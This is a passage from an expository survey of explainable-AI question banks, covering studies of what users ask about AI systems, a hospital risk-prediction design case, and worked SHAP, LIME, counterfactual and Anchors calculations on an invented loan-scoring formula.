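In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022), Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, including Liao, applied the 2020 bank to generative AI, which it was not made for. They held nine workshops with 43 software engineers from a large technology company, on tools that translate code between programming languages, complete it, or write it from a plain-English description. The engineers saw real output from such a tool, imagined themselves as a colleague called Alex, and wrote down what Alex would want to know.

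Sun and colleagues coded the questions against the 2020 bank and Lim and Dey's older types, and ended up with 11 categories. Four had not been prominent in the 2020 bank: Input, Control, Limitations, and System Requirements and Impact. Input was the most common category overall, at about 16% of questions. In the 2020 bank, Input meant training data, which Sun and colleagues call Data. They use Input for what the user can give the model, as in "How specific does the input need to be to get a good output?" Someone who can type anything has to learn what works, while a loan officer hardly needs to ask this because the application form fixes the input.

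The four categories were not equally new. Lim and Dey had already included Control, and the 2020 bank had a question about the scope of the system's capability, which overlaps with Limitations. The workshops showed, in part, that questions that are minor for one kind of system can deserve their own category for another.

Two researchers coded a first batch, discussed their differences, and then agreed on 66 of 71 items (93%). They did not correct this figure for chance, but the correction would probably be small with so many categories. The discussion matters more, because it had brought their coding closer together.

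In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) used the bank as a survey. They interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings, choosing people with varied knowledge of birds and AI. The survey listed questions from the nine categories of the 2020 bank and from a tenth, Transparency, which they added on theoretical grounds. Participants marked the questions they could already answer and those they were curious about.

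The 20 participants' survey answers suggested that they wanted to know everything. But when the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, ten said that they wouldn't go far out of their way. One participant said that they would never have thought of the questions about individual predictions, including Why and What if. Asking people which questions in a bank they want answered will therefore overstate what they need.

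All 20 did want information that would help them use the app better, and said so before the researchers showed them any sample explanations. Some wanted to know which moment in a recording the app had matched to which bird, so they could check the match. Eight wanted to see how confident the app was, and one asked for a percentage. IBM's designers had dismissed confidence scores as hard to use, but it would be a mistake to drop confidence questions from a bank because of the 2020 interviews alone.

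Kim and colleagues chose not to calculate agreement between coders. They had worked out their themes together through discussion, and argued that comparing individuals' codes afterwards would add little rigour to interpretive research. This approach is reasonable for studying what a group of users cares about, but less suitable for extending a bank, because people who weren't part of the discussion will have to apply the new entries.

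In a study from Poland, people put their questions directly to a machine. Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, built a chatbot that discussed a model predicting who would survive the sinking of the Titanic. Users could describe themselves as passengers, get their chances and ask whatever they liked, even if the chatbot had no answer. The researchers analysed 621 conversations from a two-week period, leaving out irrelevant ones and any with fewer than three queries. They counted how many conversations contained each type of question at least once:

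- General why-questions appeared in 73 conversations.
- What-if questions appeared in 72.
- "What do you know about me?" appeared in 57, but the chatbot offered a button for it.
- Questions about the data appeared in 54.
- Questions about which features mattered appeared in 31, and how to improve one's chances in 24.
- Questions about the model itself, including its accuracy, appeared in only 14.

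Only one conversation included a question about why two passengers got different predictions, and nobody asked about similar passengers, even though explaining by similar cases is a standard method. Some users made their own comparisons by changing the passenger's details and asking for another prediction. The counts for all the question types add up to 368, so at least 253 of the 621 conversations (41%) contained none of these types.

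Most users came from data science, and some may have seen a demonstration of what the chatbot could do. Its designers had also built it to answer what-if questions, so users who tried one got a reply. For these reasons, the figures are a doubtful guide to what a passenger or loan applicant would ask.

### How the method shapes the questions

Depending on the method, a category of question that looks unwanted in one study may prove common or important in another, as the results for What if show. IBM's practitioners reported hardly any counterfactual questions, and What if came last among the 11 categories in the workshops on code. But when people used a chatbot that could answer what-if questions, they asked them as often as why-questions. People shown household robots asked few questions about hypothetical problems but rated them among the most important. The systems and the units of counting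 differ, so these results can't be combined into a single ranking.

*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) compares three methods of collecting users' needs for explanation at a German company, using ordinary personnel software with no particular focus on AI. Interviewees who saw a list of types of explanation partway through named an average of 14.8 distinct needs each, compared with 4.5 in a focus group and 1.9 in an online survey. The survey still produced the longest list, 364 distinct needs, because it had 188 usable responses. Of the 133 needs from those interviews, 105 came up in neither of the other methods, so a team that uses only one method will probably miss many needs.

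However, interviews depend on people being able to say what they would want to know. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes developers who had built a system to estimate infants' risk of cerebral palsy from video. The developers asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust it, but the clinicians struggled to picture the system, even with mock-ups. The team then considered putting the system into the clinic and watching which questions came up.

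Thinking aloud during real use, as the art historians did, avoids this problem. It picks up small confusions that people would have forgotten by the time of an interview. But sessions are short, so they can miss questions that arise only after months of use or when a decision goes badly wrong. Someone absorbed in a search may also never wonder how large the training set was. The method also requires a working system.

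A written description can stand in for a system that doesn't exist yet. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026) gave 13 employees of an energy company step-by-step descriptions of tasks in two ordinary programs and asked them to note anything that needed explaining. The employees noted 153 needs, 105 about a program their company had recently introduced and 48 about Microsoft Teams, which they used every day. Burgath and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Hornbæk and colleagues compared experts reading such descriptions with users thinking aloud. Of the types of usability problem found, 24% came from both methods, 42% only from the descriptions and 34% only from the users.

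Crowdsourcing can collect many questions, including rare ones. Wachowiak and colleagues could fill 70 subcategories because they had nearly 2,000 questions from people who had seen many different robots and tasks. But these people were only imagining a robot in their home, and they saw each robot do a task only once. The researchers expect questions to change as people get used to a robot, perhaps from what it can do to why it isn't behaving as it normally does.

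Chat logs record what people type when no researcher has asked them for questions. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) uses 1,193 public chatbot conversations to classify everything people ask of chatbots, from finding facts to writing stories. Most of these requests have nothing to do with understanding the AI, but the study shows what logs leave out. A log doesn't show why someone made a request, so the researchers classified only the visible action. Some kinds of request were so rare in the logs that the researchers added them after reading earlier literature. Logs must also miss questions that users never type because they assume the chatbot can't answer.

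Shelby and colleagues built their scheme on 899 conversations and then tested it on 294 new ones, a step that would be useful for any question bank. The scheme covered all 1,247 of the users' messages in the new conversations, but this is less impressive than it sounds because one researcher did the labelling and the scheme includes a category for messages that nobody can interpret.

Whatever the method, it seems best to let people ask their own questions before showing them the bank. In Klünder's study, nine interviewees saw the list of types from the start and named an average of 11.7 distinct needs each. Another nine began without it and named 10.7, then reached 14.8 after seeing it. The groups were small, but both spent about 20 minutes on this part of the interview, so extra time doesn't explain the difference. Seeing the list too early may have narrowed people's ideas.

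Researchers also need to give people a reason to decline an explanation. Klünder describes a "why-not mentality", in which people accept any explanation because they see no downside to having it. This may have happened in the bird app survey. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asks people to rank kinds of transparency by usefulness in imagined situations, such as choosing a model for a customer chatbot, which prevents them from marking everything as equally valuable. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) sets out reasons on both sides. A person may want to know what a chatbot's operator has forbidden it to do, or may prefer not to know because the limits would discourage them from exploring.

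### Lists for medicine, language models and agents

Sipos and colleagues mention a library of users' needs in medicine, which Xin He and colleagues adapted from the 2020 bank in 2023 using medical literature. The more recent *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* draws on a qualitative study and published research. Its 14 items cover what people developing or evaluating explanations in clinical software should check and report, not what a doctor or patient might ask.

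Chatbots raise questions that lending models don't, because their operators usually give them a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* covers what people may want to know about these instructions, including the role the operator has given the chatbot, the values it should follow and the tasks it supports. The How category in the 2020 bank covers the system's general logic, but a user could get a good description of how language models work and still not learn that the operator had told the chatbot to avoid a subject.

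The survey *From Models to Systems* argues that question banks need further entries for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as search engines. These entries would cover which tools an agent used and how they affected the result. Some of the robot questions would transfer easily, because someone who has left an agent to work alone, like someone coming home to a robot's report, will probably want to know what it did before asking why.

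### Whether usability questions belong in a bank

Sipos and colleagues want the bank to include questions about the interface because users need the answers to make sense of the system. People confused by a result don't first work out whether the model or the interface confused them. In imgs.ai, the example Sipos and colleagues use, one control selects the embedding, so a user who asks what it does is also asking how the system decides that two pictures are alike. The bird app offers further evidence, since all its users wanted help working with the AI.

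The main argument against extending the bank is that it could grow to include almost any question about software. Droste and colleagues already have a general scheme for those questions, with separate categories for interaction, the user interface and system behaviour. Klünder used it, as did Burgath and colleagues. A longer bank is also harder to use, and a team could answer a dozen easy questions about buttons while leaving "Why was this applicant refused?" unanswered. Klünder cites research by Chazette and colleagues which found that more explanation can make software harder to use.

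Coders may also find the boundary hard to draw. In Burgath and colleagues' study, two coders reached a respectable chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 overall, but they used the user-interface category only twice between them and never for the same remark. Two cases are too few to reject the category, and it may have been rare because participants read descriptions of tasks and had no screen in front of them. In Klünder's survey, where people knew the software, interface needs made up 17% to 18% of the total.

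On balance, usability questions are worth collecting, because leaving them out hides obstacles to understanding. But they should have their own heading. A team can sort the questions by asking whether the answer would change if someone replaced the model but kept the same screen. The answer to "What does this embedding change?" would change, so it belongs with the questions about the model, while "Does this clear my selection?" belongs under usability. A lender that reports how many questions its system can answer should leave usability questions out of the count.

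## Choosing the questions for a particular system

Few teams could build answers to all 50 or so questions in a bank, so most have to choose which ones to answer. Liao and colleagues (2020) sketched how a designer and a data scientist could use the bank to make that choice. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues turned the sketch into four steps and tried them on a system that predicts which patients are at risk.

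| Step | Who takes part | What it produces | What to do without users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Elicit questions | Designers and users | Questions, people's reasons for asking them, and what they expect of an answer | The team goes through the question bank and marks what probably applies |
| 2. Sort and rank them | Designers, sometimes the whole team | Priority categories and a list of user requirements | The team can still sort the questions from step 1 and vote on priorities |
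| 3. Match them to techniques | Designers and AI engineers | A set of explanations that the design should include | This step needs no users |
| 4. Design and evaluate | Designers, AI engineers and preferably users | A prototype, improved over several rounds | The team checks the prototype against the user requirements |

A team that can reach only a few users can ask them to go through the bank as a checklist, ideally after they have asked their own questions. For a system too new for people to imagine, a rough prototype or a written description can prompt questions. Written descriptions also save staff time. The employees studied by Burgath and colleagues each noted about 12 needs in about 45 minutes, with no interviewer.

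Having no users at all is more serious, because the same people then guess the requirements in step 1 and decide in step 4 whether the design meets them. A wrong guess can therefore go uncorrected. Personas, invented users who each represent a type of real user, may help if they are based on data. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), which sets out another workflow for explanation requirements, cites five personas that researchers derived from 61 people's answers about recommender systems.

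### The hospital case

In 2020, a team from the researchers' company was working with a large hospital on a system to predict adverse events, such as unplanned admissions. The model was a deep neural network trained mainly on claims to Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people. Doctors and nurses would use its predictions to find high-risk patients and plan their care.

The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, four recruited through the company and five at the hospital. For the first half of each interview, the participants talked about how they assessed patients' risks and prevented unplanned admissions, without any mention of explanations. They then imagined how an AI system could help. Once the participants had a definite task in mind, the interviewers asked them what they would want to know about the system, why, and what a good answer would look like.

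This produced 54 questions, between 3 and 12 from each person, and 37 passages about reasons and expectations. The participant who asked 12, or 22% of the total, had a lot of experience with AI. She wanted to know a patient's main risk factors, what had worked for similar patients, and who was in the training data.

The team sorted the questions with the help of the 2020 bank. This took some translation, because clinicians asked about things like a patient's other illnesses where the bank has "Why is this instance given this prediction?" Four categories became priorities:

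- All nine participants asked Why.
- Six asked How to be that, in the form of what they could do to reduce a patient's risk.
- Five asked about Data, the new name for the bank's Input category.
- Four asked about Performance.

Liao and colleagues write that the team ranked categories by the number of questions, but the counts they give are of people. Counting people is safer with a group this small because one participant can't raise a category's rank by asking many questions.

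From the 37 passages, the team drew five user requirements. The explanations should help clinicians to

1. discover information about a patient that isn't obvious;
2. decide on the most actionable next steps in the patient's care;
3. decide whether to spend more time on the patient;
4. judge how reliable a particular prediction is; and
5. feel more confident about using the system.

The last one needs care, because an explanation that was convincing but false could meet it.

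For step 3, designers and engineers worked from a guide that pairs each question category with suitable explanations and software. Neither group could have done this well alone, for reasons that *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) puts in symbols. Let ω be what a person is uncertain about, and E\*(ω) the set of explanations that would resolve it. The choice of an explanation ê fails when

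ê ∉ E\*(ω).

Users may choose badly because they don't know what each technique can do, and developers, who do know, may not understand what the user is really asking.

The hospital team answered the Why questions with a chart of how much each of the patient's features raised or lowered the predicted risk. For the Data questions, they added a pop-up panel describing the source, size and demographics of the training data, and which common kinds of data it lacked. They had fewer techniques to choose from because someone had already picked the neural network for its accuracy. A team that collects questions before picking a model can choose a simpler one that people can read directly.

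The answer to the Performance questions was weaker. Participants had asked about the system's limits, such as which patients it might work less well for. The engineers could have described these limits in general terms but doubted that the descriptions would apply widely or be of much use, so the team decided to show how certain the model was about each prediction. This is useful, but it doesn't tell clinicians which patients the system might work less well for, because a model can be very certain and still be wrong about a type of patient that was rare in its training data.

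### How the first "How to be that" answer failed

For "How to be that", the team chose the Contrastive Explanation Method, an algorithm that looks for features whose change would alter the prediction and estimates how much difference each change would make. The team hoped these estimates would help clinicians decide where to spend their time, since a factor with a tiny effect might not be worth treating.

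The first design displayed the algorithm's output, a list of risk factors to eliminate, each with the resulting drop in predicted risk. The list included a history of mood disorders and a past visit to the emergency department, which no doctor can undo. One participant had said in the interviews that suggestions must come with reasonable actions at a reasonable cost, and that they couldn't start "calling everyone born in July".

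When the team checked the design against the second requirement, on next steps, they found two faults. The algorithm didn't account for whether anyone could change a feature, or how difficult that would be. Where change was possible, the list showed the clinician what to change but not how.

To fix the first fault, the engineers added constraints to stop the algorithm suggesting features the team considered unchangeable. For the second, data scientists and designers listed the most common features and, with advice from healthcare experts, linked them to guidelines or services where they could. "Pneumonia risk" now led to information about the vaccine and a link to order it, and "smoking" led to advice on quitting and support programmes.

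The improved version still has a problem. The clinicians had asked how to lower a patient's risk, but the bank's question is about how to change the prediction. A past emergency visit may predict readmission without causing it, and the same could be true of features that a doctor can change. Changing such a feature would lower the model's score without helping the patient. The advice on smoking can be trusted because medical evidence from outside the model supports it.

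### Why the reasons need their own analysis

The first design was an acceptable answer to the bank's "How to be that" question, because it named changes that would have lowered the predicted risk. The team noticed the problem only because they had separately written down why clinicians wanted the answer. With only a list of questions to check, they could have marked this one as answered.

Liao and colleagues recommend grouping the reasons separately from the questions and judging the whole design against those reasons, because reasons and questions don't match up one to one. Participants asked Why for any of the first four reasons on the list. A chart of risk factors may well help a doctor who asks Why because she wants to understand the patient. If she asks because she doubts the prediction, she may need to know whether the model has learned from patients like this one, which is a question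 about data. The participant with 12 questions asked about both the algorithm and the training data for a single reason, which was to learn when to rely on her own experience instead.

Users' reasons for asking a question can also determine which explanation method suits them. In the 2020 interviews by Liao and colleagues, a designer of supply-chain software said that users ask why a delivery will be late because the cause determines what they do next. They can do nothing about the weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem. Another interviewee said that natural-resource analysts already reasoned by analogy, so similar past cases would give them more useful clues. Both groups might ask "Why?", but a list of the most influential features would suit the supply-chain users better than the analysts.

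### How well tested the process is

The evidence for the process comes from one company. Liao and colleagues developed it in workshops with 11 volunteers there and revised it after feedback from 10 more practitioners. The hospital is the only case they followed from beginning to end. A second team, working on crime analytics, had finished only the first two steps. Its users also asked about matters outside the question bank, such as how to configure their own models.

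The hospital team also included several researchers in explainable AI, so other teams may find it much harder to match questions to techniques. The team caught the faulty list in an internal review. Designers later showed a prototype to the same nine clinicians, but the results of the last round and the final system are confidential. The published case is therefore good evidence that a capable team can follow the steps and catch a bad design, but it provides no evidence that clinicians made better decisions.

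The researchers also did not compare their process with another, although they mention alternatives. Eiband and colleagues, for instance, had proposed a process in which users and designers first settle what to explain and then how. A team using that process might have spotted the unchangeable risk factors just as quickly. Later studies have borrowed parts of the researchers' method. Sun and colleagues, Liao among them, used the first half in their workshops on code generators. *Information That Matters* adapted the idea for people affected by algorithmic decisions, giving participants explanations in reply to their questions to see how their understanding changed. This reuse suggests that researchers find the method practical, but it does not show that the method helps teams choose better questions.

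### Ranking questions by more than frequency

The hospital team ranked by frequency, which is simple but can drop questions that matter. If they had kept only the categories that more than half of the participants raised, they would have lost Performance, which four of the nine asked about. But one of their five requirements was to help clinicians judge whether a prediction is reliable. Similarly, some of the less common questions in the household-robot study were rated the most important.

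Small samples make this worse. Suppose that one clinician in ten would ask a certain question. The chance that none of nine clinicians picked at random would ask it is

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39,

so the team would miss it altogether almost four times in ten.

Frequency also depends on how broadly the team defines its categories. In the interviews reported by Klünder, nine people who had not yet seen a list of types named 103 needs, of which 96 were distinct. Almost no need came up twice until someone grouped them into categories, and a broad category will look more common than a narrow one.

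Voting is one alternative. In the workshops run by Sun and colleagues, participants had seven minutes to post questions on a shared board, grouped similar ones, and then cast up to three votes each for the most important. A question that only one person thought of can win, because the others see it before they vote. But voting still measures popularity, and people may not vote for a question whose answer mainly protects someone else.

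Liao and colleagues also suggest charting questions by value to the user and feasibility, then picking those that are both important and fairly easy to answer. A team that does this may drop a vital question because it is difficult. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, starts from the consequences of a decision. Its *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* advises organisations to prioritise, in most cases, explaining the rationale for the decision and who is responsible for it. Responsibility was missing from the 2020 bank until the art historians' questions led researchers to add it.

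A team can rank the questions by stakes, meaning the harm that could follow if nobody answers them, and use frequency to order those with equal stakes. Feasibility then affects how and when the team answers a question, but not whether it stays on the list, so an easy question can't displace a vital one.

Imagine that a lender has interviewed ten loan officers and has time to work on three questions.

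| Question | Officers who asked | Stakes (1–3) | Ease of answering (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model advise refusal? | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| What does the score mean? | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| What data did the model learn from? | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| For which applicants is it often wrong? | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the lender chose questions by frequency, it would leave out the last one. Multiplying the three numbers in each row would also leave it out, since it would score 3 while the others scored 54, 36 and 15. Sorting by stakes puts it second and leaves out the question about training data instead.

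The lender will struggle to answer this question, because it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Until it has better evidence, it can tell officers that the error rates are unknown and have a second person review unusual applications. The stakes scores depend on judgement, so people who don't have to build the answers should help to set them. For the lender, these people should include someone who speaks for applicants.

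### What an auditor would choose

An auditor might give the question about training data a 3, because biased data could make the lender's decisions unlawful even if no loan officer asks about it. Unlike designers, who start from what users want to know, auditors start from what an organisation has to demonstrate. According to *AuditMAI* (2024), audit questions can come from legislation, certification standards or known risks, such as someone fooling the model with a deliberately misleading input.

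Feasibility also means something different for an auditor. *AuditMAI* defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant evidence for answering concrete questions. If a lender has no evidence about its error rates, a designer may postpone questions about them until a later version, but an auditor should report the gap as a finding.

Auditors also ask about the organisation around the model. The AI framework from GAO, the US government's audit office, gives auditors questions and procedures under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. The 2020 bank covers data and performance but has little on governance or monitoring. At the hospital, a doctor would ask why the system rated this patient as high-risk, while an auditor would ask who approved the system, whether it makes more errors for some groups of patients, and who has checked it since it came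 into use.

One set of answers is unlikely to suit both users and auditors. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality and accountability that regulators and auditors need may conflict with the simplicity that users want. For example, a doctor with a few minutes per patient can't read an audit file and might need a pop-up panel instead, but that panel wouldn't give an auditor enough to rely on.

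Outside examiners also differ from one another. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* describes the IEEE P7001 standard on transparency, which separates safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses from end users and the wider public. A certifier has to consider how the system will behave across all patients. An investigator starts with one patient who came to harm and asks "Why?", as the doctor did, but needs records of what the system showed at the time.

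## Computing an answer to each type of question

Answering questions in six of the nine categories in the 2020 bank usually means running a calculation on the model, while the other three require looking things up and measuring them. The 2021 guide by Liao and colleagues lists techniques for every category, but a technique's name doesn't show what its answer will look like or how much the answer depends on the engineer's settings. Both are easier to see in a model small enough to check by hand.

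Suppose that the lender scores applicants with the formula

s = 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt − 0.8 × late payments,

where income and debt are in thousands, and that the model advises approval if s is at least 0. Bob has an income of 40, a debt of 30 and one late payment, so his score is

s = 1.6 − 1.5 − 0.8 = −0.7,

and the model advises refusal. The average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 20 and half a late payment, and so a score of 2.0 − 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Nobody would need software to explain this invented formula, but it allows a check on every answer that the software would give.

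### Why: dividing up the score

The usual answer to a Why question is a feature attribution, a set of numbers that measure how much each feature contributed. Bob's score is 1.3 below the average applicant's, and an attribution divides this gap among his income, his debt and his late payment.

One way to divide the difference between Bob's score and the average applicant's is to start from the average applicant and put in Bob's figures one at a time. Changing the income from 50 to 40 lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.2. Changing the debt from 20 to 30 lowers it to −0.3, and changing the late payments from 0.5 to 1 lowers it to −0.7. The contributions are −0.4, −0.5 and −0.4, which add up to −1.3.

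In many models, a feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features are entered. Suppose the lender took off another 0.6 from anyone with both a debt above 25 and at least one late payment. The whole penalty would seem to be due to whichever of Bob's debt and late payment was entered second. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, so each of the two would get half the penalty. The Shapley values would be −0.8 for debt, −0.7 for the late payment and −0.4 for income.

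Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. For a feature i, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where F is the set of all features, the sum runs over every set S of features other than i, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have Bob's values and the rest have average ones. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one, and 1/3 for the set of two. Under the lender's original formula, Bob's income lowers the score by 0.4 whatever is already in place, so its value is

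(1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3) × (−0.4) = −0.4.

The same sum gives −0.5 for debt and −0.4 for the late payment.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on these values. They proved that no other way of adding up contributions has all of three properties:

- The contributions, added to the starting value, give the model's actual output.
- A feature that is missing from the case gets zero.
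- If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

For a linear model with independent features, they also give a shortcut. Each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so Bob's debt contributes −0.05 × (30 − 20) = −0.5. Under their general definition, the starting value is the average prediction, 0.6, and adding the contributions gives Bob's score of −0.7. Their statement of the shortcut instead starts from the model's constant term, which is 0 here and would give −1.3.

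The proof establishes how to divide the gap between two scores, but the engineer still has to choose a baseline, the starting point Bob is compared with. Bob was hoping for approval, so the engineer might use the average approved applicant. If that person has an income of 60, a debt of 20 and no late payments, the baseline score is 1.4 and Bob's contributions become −0.8 for income, −0.5 for debt and −0.8 for late payments. Debt was the largest contribution and is now the smallest. If Bob asks about his neighbour, who has the same salary, a debt of 15 and no late payments, the engineer can use the neighbour's file as the baseline. The contributions are then 0, −0.75 and −0.8.

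The engineer also has to decide whether to explain the score or the verdict. Suppose approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. Putting any one of Bob's figures into the average applicant's file leaves that applicant approved, but putting in any two leads to a refusal, so each feature gets −1/3. Bob would hear that the three features mattered equally to the verdict, whereas an explanation of his score would put debt first.

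### Estimating attributions for models nobody can read

Even if nobody can read a model, software can compute Shapley values by feeding it altered files and recording the outputs, but there are two problems. The number of sets S doubles with every feature, so three features need 8 evaluations and 30 need over a billion. Most models also cannot process a file with blanks, so the software needs substitute values for the features outside S.

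SHAP fills the blanks by averaging. It defines v(S) as the model's expected output given Bob's values for the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(z) | z_S = x_S ].

To estimate this properly, an engineer would need to know, for example, which debts are usual for people with Bob's income. A common shortcut is to treat the features as independent and fill in the missing values from other applicants' files.

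Kernel SHAP, a version that works on any model, reduces the number of evaluations by using only a sample of the sets. It fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, and the coefficients estimate the Shapley values. With M features in all, a set of k features gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ],

where C(M, k) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one counts 70 times as much as a set of five. Lundberg and Lee derived these weights by working out which ones would make the regression return Shapley values.

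The older method LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a surrogate model to the neighbourhood of one case. It makes up altered versions of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

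while using at most K features. D is the distance from the original case x, and the width σ sets how large the neighbourhood is. An altered case at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 if σ is 1, but 0.89 if σ is 3.

If LIME worked directly with Bob's three figures and could use all of them, it would recover the lender's weights, 0.04, −0.05 and −0.8. These are slopes, the effect of one more unit of each feature, while SHAP's numbers are shares of a gap. Late payments have the largest number in LIME's answer and debt has the largest in SHAP's, and both answers describe the formula correctly. An interface that labels either set of numbers "importance" hides this difference.

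For text and images, LIME usually switches parts of the input on and off, such as single words or patches of a picture. People can then read the explanation even if the model uses features they could not understand. But such an explanation cannot show some patterns, and Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches could explain.

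A good Why answer can reveal a flaw in a classifier that its accuracy figure alone would not. The LIME paper describes a classifier that was trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism and got 94% of the test messages right. For one message, LIME attributed the prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

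### Why not and How to be that: the smallest change

Bob needs a counterfactual explanation to learn what would have got him the loan, because attributions do not show this. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, ideally as small as possible, that would have produced a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who had an income of £30,000 and would have got a loan with £45,000.

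Bob needs another 0.7 points. Three single changes would each be enough:

- His income rises from 40 to 57.5, since 17.5 × 0.04 = 0.7.
- His debt falls from 30 to 16, since 14 × 0.05 = 0.7.
- He has no late payment, which adds 0.8 and brings the score to 0.1.

Debt has the largest attribution, but reducing Bob's debt to the average of 20 would leave his score at −0.2, which is still a refusal. Clearing his one late payment would be enough to get him approved. SHAP gives the late payment only −0.4 because it compares Bob with an average applicant, who has half a late payment, while the counterfactual removes a whole one. A lender that gave Bob his attributions as advice would direct him to his debt instead of the late payment.

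The same calculation can answer "Why not" and "How to be that", but the two questions need different limits on what the answer can name. An answer to "Why not" can name something Bob cannot change, because he wants to understand or contest the refusal, but an answer to "How to be that" has to name something he can do. Bob can pay his bill tomorrow if the lender counts bills that are overdue now, but he can only wait if it counts every late payment in the past two years. At the hospital, the first list of suggestions failed because it had no such limits.

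The smallest change depends on how the engineer measures distance. In the model's units, removing the late payment is a change of 1, compared with 14 for debt and 17.5 for income. But a thousand in income and one late payment are hardly comparable. The engineer can instead divide each change by the feature's typical spread, which is how far applicants usually are from the average. If the spreads are 25 for income, 10 for debt and 0.5 for late payments, the changes become 0.7 for income, 1.4 for debt and 2 for the late payment. The income change is now the smallest, though a raise of 17,500 may be the hardest for Bob to get.

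Offering several options avoids relying entirely on one measure. DiCE, introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), searches for a set of changed files that flip the prediction, stay close to the original and differ from one another. It then adjusts the results so that each changes fewer features. Users can set the weights in the distance measure and restrict how features may change. For Bob, one option might be raising his income to 50 and cutting his debt to 24, which brings his score to exactly 0.

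*Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) mentions plausibility and actionability as further constraints. Plausibility means that such an applicant could exist, not that the explanation sounds convincing. Wachter and colleagues, for instance, suggest changing a person's income and career together to keep the imagined future realistic.

A counterfactual describes only the model, as did the changes suggested at the hospital. Wachter and colleagues compare a counterfactual to a statement about someone's beliefs, which can be accurate even if the beliefs are silly.

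### What if and How to still be this: trying other files

What if questions are the easiest to answer, because the person asking has already chosen the change. If Bob asks what would happen with an income of 55, the software runs the model again and gets

s = 2.2 − 1.5 − 0.8 = −0.1,

which is still a refusal. The only difficulty is deciding what else should change. If Bob would have to borrow 5 for a car to reach the better-paid job, his debt would be 35 and his score −0.35.

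Software can also plot the score against every possible income while keeping the rest of Bob's file unchanged. This is called a *ceteris paribus* plot, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Bob's is a straight line that reaches 0 at an income of 57.5. The dialogue system in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) used such explanations to show how changing a feature affects the prediction.

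The same line also gives the answer to "How to still be this". With Bob's debt and late payment unchanged, the model refuses him at any income below 57.5. His neighbour, whom the model approved, might ask how much more he could borrow and still be approved. His debt could rise from 15 to 32 before the model refused him.

With many features, it is not practical to list every safe combination. The system in that study used Anchors for this question, a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, that looks for a short rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. A rule A counts as an anchor for a case x if x satisfies it and

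P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ τ,

where z is a randomly altered version of the case. This probability is the rule's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.95. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, each time choosing the one that seems to raise precision most. Among the rules that pass, the method prefers those with wide coverage, meaning that they apply to many cases.

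The precision of an anchor depends on which altered cases the software samples. Suppose the search has reached the rule "debt of 30 and one late payment", and 90% of the incomes it samples are below 57.5. The model then refuses 90% of the altered applicants, less than the required 95%, so the search adds a condition on income. The new rule, "income below 57.5, debt of 30 and one late payment", has a precision of 100%. If 96% of the sampled incomes had been below 57.5, the shorter rule would have passed, and Bob might have concluded that his income made no difference.

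Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted which loans on the website Lending Club would go bad. For one applicant, the anchor was a credit score of 649 or less, whatever else was in the file. Rules like this have an advantage over LIME's weights because they include the conditions under which they apply. In the researchers' example of a model judging film reviews, "not" counts as positive in "not bad" and negative in "not good". A reader who saw only the weights for the first sentence could easily misjudge the second.

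### How: describing the whole model

For a formula this simple, the weights completely answer a How question. They show, for example, that one late payment cancels out 20 of income. But they don't show which feature matters most, because each weight's size depends on its feature's units. Multiplying each weight by the feature's typical spread gives 1.0 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0.4 for late payments. Income therefore accounts for most of the variation among applicants, even though debt made the largest contribution to Bob's score. If the spread is the average distance from the mean, these figures are also the average size of each feature's SHAP values.

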